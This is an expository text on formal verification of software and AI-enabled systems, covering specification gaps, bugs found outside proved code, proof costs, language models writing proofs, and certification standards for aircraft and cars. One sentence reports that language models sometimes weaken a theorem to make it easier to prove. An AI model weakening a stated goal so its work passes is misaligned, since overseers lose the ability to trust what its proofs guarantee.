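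Many skills may have no short program. If someone labelled a million images "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, any program that reproduced the labels would almost certainly need about a million bits, because the labels would have no pattern. Recognising pedestrians is less arbitrary, but it may depend on so many separate facts about clothing, posture, light and shadow that the network's weights are already close to the shortest description. Programmers tried for decades to write such rules by hand, and trained networks eventually outperformed those rules.

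The lack of a specification is a more serious problem than length, since Rocq has already checked 180 million lines of proof. For binary addition, engineers can specify what the program must do and check the program against that, whether or not MIPS extracted the network's algorithm faithfully. For recognizing pedestrians, they have no such specification, so they could at best prove that the new code gives the same answers as the network, including the wrong ones.

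This leaves the proposal a fairly narrow role, in tasks where people can specify the result but neither they nor a language model can find the program directly. There will be fewer of these tasks as language models get better at vericoding. Verified code may also replace parts of a larger system. In a car that estimates the gap from a camera image, converting the other vehicle's position in the image to a distance in metres is mostly geometry. Engineers could use verified code for that step, but they would still need the network to find the vehicle in the image.

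## Practical obstacles and failures of proved systems

### Missing and incomplete specifications

Nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian, so engineers who want a guarantee for a pedestrian detector usually use a collection of labelled images instead. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". They define a network's error as the probability that it gives a wrong answer on an input from its actual use. Engineers can set a limit on this error and use independent samples to test whether the network stays within it, as they would test a driving rule on independent drives.

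For a network that recognises objects in images, the right answer is whatever the people labelling the images decided. When they disagree, for example about a figure half hidden behind a van, some error remains however well engineers train the network. The error also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs in use, which engineers have to estimate.

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by a minimum distance from every object. This works well for physical quantities, because radar can measure the distance to a pedestrian or a bollard without telling them apart. It also lets engineers combine imperfect parts. Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians a year and its camera network misses one in 10,000. The chance of at least one miss in a year is about 10%. If the car also has a radar that misses one in 100, independently of the camera, the chance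 that both miss the same pedestrian during the year is 0.1%. However, heavy rain may impair both sensors at once, so engineers would also have to test whether their misses are independent.

The proposal helps less when the vehicle's own requirement mentions pedestrians. A car must give way to a person waiting at a crossing but not to a postbox beside it, and a minimum distance can't express that difference. Seshia and colleagues accept that testers still need at least an approximate specification of the learned component, and suggest inferring one from examples of behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing both the whole system and the component, because analysing the component alone may miss risks from its interactions with other parts.

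A specification can be incomplete even when the task is easy to define. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by Gernot Heiser, uses the example of sorting a list of whole numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order and as long as the input. A program that ignores the input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the required length, satisfies it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out that program, but still allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists.

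An experiment in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) suggests that finding bugs depends heavily on knowing which rules the program should follow. The language model Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs in widely used software, each of which broke such a rule. In one method, the model tried to prove the code correct informally, without a proof checker. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), this method found 8 bugs when the model had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. Ordinary code review by the model found 11 without the supplied rules and 20 with them. Supplying the broken rule also narrows the search, so the difference probably overstates the value of a general specification.

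Models are getting better at inferring the rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given any rules, although recent models could also recall many of the older bugs from their training. But if engineers let a model infer a specification from faulty code, the model may treat the fault as intended behavior.

The best remedy so far is to test the specification as well as the program. In negative testing, engineers break the program and check that verification now fails. If it still succeeds, the specification has a gap. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found such a gap in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of data on several servers. IronFleet recognises repeated requests and carries out each one only once, which matters if the request is a payment. The researchers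 disabled this function by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider this function part of the property they had set out to prove.

### Faults outside the proved code

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16, but none in the protocols that keep the servers' copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right.

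Eleven of the bugs affected the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer crashed the server when only part of a client request had arrived. It also deleted the old copy of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over a connection that could lose or duplicate messages. Three more were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. One was the gap in IronFleet, and the other was a check in a Chapar example that could never fail because it repeated the condition for reaching it.

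One shim-layer bug is harder to classify. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash happened in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the results suggest testing the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which usually came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three.

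Compilers allow a more direct comparison between proved and unproved code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) presented Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including the verified CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

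Six of these errors came from CompCert's front end, which reads the source text and was then unverified. Two other bugs came from a description of the PowerPC processor that left out the maximum size of a number in one instruction. CompCert therefore generated invalid instructions, but the next tool in the chain rejected them. Csmith found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, which optimises the program, but found none in CompCert's, even after six years of processor time. The developers then extended the proofs to more of the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because all the compilers were given the same kind of test. It doesn't cover the whole language, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

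The memory error that kirancodes found in 2026 was also outside the proofs. The verified program, lean-zip, has a theorem that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone does not guarantee that the program makes any data smaller. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then asked it to find faults. In about 105 million test runs over 19 hours, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

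The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. An attacker can build a 156-byte ZIP file that gives n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can represent. The sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and may write far more than that. Claude also found that a ZIP file could crash lean-zip if it falsely listed its contents as several exabytes of data. That fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved.

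In SP1 Hypercube, the problem was in the theorems. SP1 is a virtual machine from Succinct Labs that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran the program correctly. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions in Lean against the official definition of RISC-V processors. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a bug in one of them, JALR, which makes a program jump to another address. A RISC-V processor calculates the address by adding two numbers and setting the last binary digit of the sum to 0. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 left out the second step and required the address to be divisible by 4, so a sum of 1,001 crashed the part of SP1 that produces the evidence.

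The theorem about JALR was true, but it assumed the uncorrected sum was divisible by 4, so it did not cover the inputs that caused the crash. A standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug. Alex Hicks then had a language model list the assumptions of every theorem and compare them with the RISC-V definition. One theorem required the same value to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible, so it was true but proved nothing. Four others compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the definition for loading one byte. Other proofs were unfinished or missing, and Gunton counts 51 of the 62 instructions as fully proved.

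| System | Proved part | Specification or theorem | Unproved code and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | No protocol bugs | 2 bugs | 11 in or below the shim layer, 3 in verification tools |
| CompCert | No bugs in the optimising part | 2 bugs from an incomplete processor description | 6 wrong-code bugs in the front end |
| lean-zip | No memory errors | No theorem about reading archives | 1 bug in the Lean runtime, 1 in the archive reader |
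| SP1 Hypercube | 51 instructions fully proved | JALR's precondition, one empty theorem, four with the wrong definition | JALR's missing step |

Engineers can reduce such faults by proving more of the system, as CompCert's developers did, and by testing the boundary of the unproved part. Gunton also recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system, because it is hard to tell what many small ones guarantee together. Developers should record the exact versions of the code and standard they used, and have someone new review the theorems before announcing a result. They should take similar care with rounding errors in neural-network verifiers.

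### Cost and skill

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its developers completed the proof that its C code meets its specification in July 2009. People often give the cost as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser corrects these figures: people wrote 165,000 of the lines and software generated the rest, and only 11 of the 20 person-years went into verifying seL4 itself. The remaining years paid for reusable material such as libraries of proved facts. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, puts the whole project, including design and programming, at about 25 person-years and estimated that a repeat would take fewer than 10.

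Researchers often compare such projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser objects that the specification matters more. As the sorting example shows, a fuller specification takes more proof even if the code stays the same. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found in a 2015 study that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement to be proved. The table applies this relationship to four verified systems, using Heiser's figures in thousands of lines.

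| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

seL4 looks the least efficient by the usual measure, but by the measure in the last column it did better than CertiKOS and slightly better than SeKVM. Ironclad needed the least proof because its developers used Dafny, which finds many proof steps automatically. Four systems are too few to confirm the square law.

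If proof size grows with the square of specification size, splitting a system into five equal, independent modules would cut the total proof to a fifth, since each module would need a twenty-fifth of the original proof. Real modules save less, because someone must also prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that seL4 could gain much this way, because almost every part of it depends on every other part.

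In *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) studied people who write proofs in languages such as Dafny. They collected 1,420 questions from Stack Overflow and surveyed 31 practitioners, 18 of them beginners. About 65% of respondents had trouble designing a proof strategy that the tool would accept, and 48% had trouble completing one. When asked for further problems, they most often named slow tools and poor error messages. Most did not find loop invariants difficult, unlike the students who tried CorC and KeY. The survey may understate the difficulties, because the researchers recruited partly among Dafny contributors and verification professionals, and people who had given up were less likely to take part.

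Language models now do much of this work. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about one of the compiler's steps in about four days. At seL4's average of 15,000 lines per person-year, this would have taken a person about six months. The developer had needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. Anthropic and Theorem also used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that has historically taken experts years.

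In April 2025, Heiser did not expect anyone to soon verify a system like seL4 at a much lower cost. These results make that forecast look doubtful, although neither project involved a kernel whose parts all depend on each other.

The CertiRocq developer wrote no proof code but chose which obligation to tackle next and explained the reasoning in plain language when Claude got stuck. Claude also adapted a technique that the developer had already used and published for a related step. In another project, Claude turned a 45-page handwritten proof into 4,400 lines of checked proof over a weekend and found a small error in the original.

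Since models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, people still have to decide what to prove, check that the theorem means what they intended, and decide which tools and assumptions to trust. The SP1 audit suggests that a model can also help with these checks if someone gives it an independent standard for comparison.

### When the system or its surroundings change

A proof applies to one version of a system. Retraining changes a network's weights, so engineers generally have to repeat any test or verification of the network itself. Guarantees from shields and output layers still hold.

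Sometimes engineers can reuse part of the old evidence. Suppose the car's controller tolerates an error of 1 metre in the estimated gap, and tests have shown that the old network's error exceeds 0.8 metres on at most 1% of images. If a verifier proves that the retrained network's estimate never differs from the old one's by more than 0.2 metres, the new error exceeds 1 metre on at most 1% of images. The engineers need no new test drives, as long as the images come from the same distribution. But engineers usually retrain a network to change some estimates by more than 0.2 metres, and verifiers may not be able to handle a large network.

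Engineers can update proofs of ordinary software incrementally. After a change, the proof tool rechecks the affected parts and lists the steps that no longer hold, and engineers repair only those steps. The work stays small if the change leaves the component's specification intact, because proofs about other components rely only on that specification. But a change to a widely used invariant can affect almost the whole proof.

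seL4 has both kinds of change, and the repairs never end. By 2022 its proofs had grown to more than a million lines, as Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, reports. Its largest new feature lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes the correctness proof for this version on RISC-V processors, completed in 2026, as years in the making. The proof for 64-bit Arm processors was still in progress in July, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), which also fixed several faults that the proof work had uncovered. Users who need a feature before its proof is ready have to run an unverified version. The next release, 17.0.0, fixed problems in such versions and in code that the proofs do not cover, some of which Anthropic had reported.

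Developers can also fix a program without updating its proof. Succinct corrected the JALR bug in version 6.1.0 of SP1, but Gunton's team did not update the Lean proofs. Gunton recommends rebuilding the proofs after every relevant change to the code, so that any mismatch shows up immediately. Language models should make this easier. Claude extended the CertiRocq proof to a stronger property and a more complex source language, though with some difficulty.

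When a change in the environment makes one of a proof's assumptions false, rechecking the proof doesn't help, because every step is still valid. Engineers therefore need to monitor the assumptions, as Seshia and colleagues propose, and ideally choose ones that the system can also explain to a human operator. They may have to accept a stricter assumption than the proof needs, because the least restrictive one may be impossible to measure in time.

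A fixed limit, such as w never falling below −2, is the easiest kind of assumption to monitor. Engineers can set the alarm at −1.8 so that the car switches to its fallback before the assumption fails, but this causes more false alarms.

A statistical assumption is harder to monitor, because rare errors are expected even when it holds. Suppose the car's camera and radar normally disagree in 1% of readings, and an alarm sounds if they disagree in at least five of a batch of 100. If the readings are independent, a false alarm occurs in about 0.3% of batches. But if the true rate rises to 5%, the alarm misses the change in about 44% of batches. Larger batches make the alarm more reliable, but they take longer to collect.

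### Certification

Regulators must decide which evidence to accept before a proved or tested system can carry passengers. For aircraft software, developers normally follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Its requirements are stricter when a failure could cause more harm. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives. They must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change that decision's outcome.

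DO-178C does not require developers to calculate a failure probability for the software, and testing could hardly establish one as low as aviation rules require. Those rules generally limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, to support that figure with 95% confidence.

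The supplement DO-333 lets developers replace some of the reviews and tests with formal proofs. They must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify the claim that their method never accepts a false property, and state and justify every assumption. If they prove a property of the source code, they also need evidence that the compiler preserves it. They still have to test the software on the actual hardware. These rules would have caught some of the problems in the verified systems above, since they require developers to examine the assumptions and the boundary with the hardware.

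Neural networks fit DO-178C poorly because no one can link a single weight to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, provided their networks stop learning before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must also give numerical bounds on the network's performance on new data, so statistical guarantees are a formal part of the process. Proofs can support narrower claims, such as the claim that small changes in the input do not alter the output. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on this guidance.

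Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two of the standards that car makers use. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, because of limited performance or an incomplete specification. A broken camera cable falls under the first standard, and a working camera whose network overlooks a pedestrian in fog falls under the second.

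ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, much as Seshia and colleagues suggest. They then build an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to its evidence. The evidence can include proofs, statistical tests, data checks and monitoring after sale. The document sets no general limit on error rates, so developers have to justify one for each use.

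Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards offered only high-level principles and left developers to choose concrete methods. EASA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 have since added detail, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists adequate evidence for certification as an open challenge in 2026. One of its case studies is a mine-inspection drone that must find its own way back if it loses its signal. The team combined hazard analysis, safety requirements, a study of how one failure might cause another, laboratory experiments and simulated flights. An assessor of such evidence has to judge whether the simulated mine resembles the real one, which neither a proof nor a confidence level can establish.
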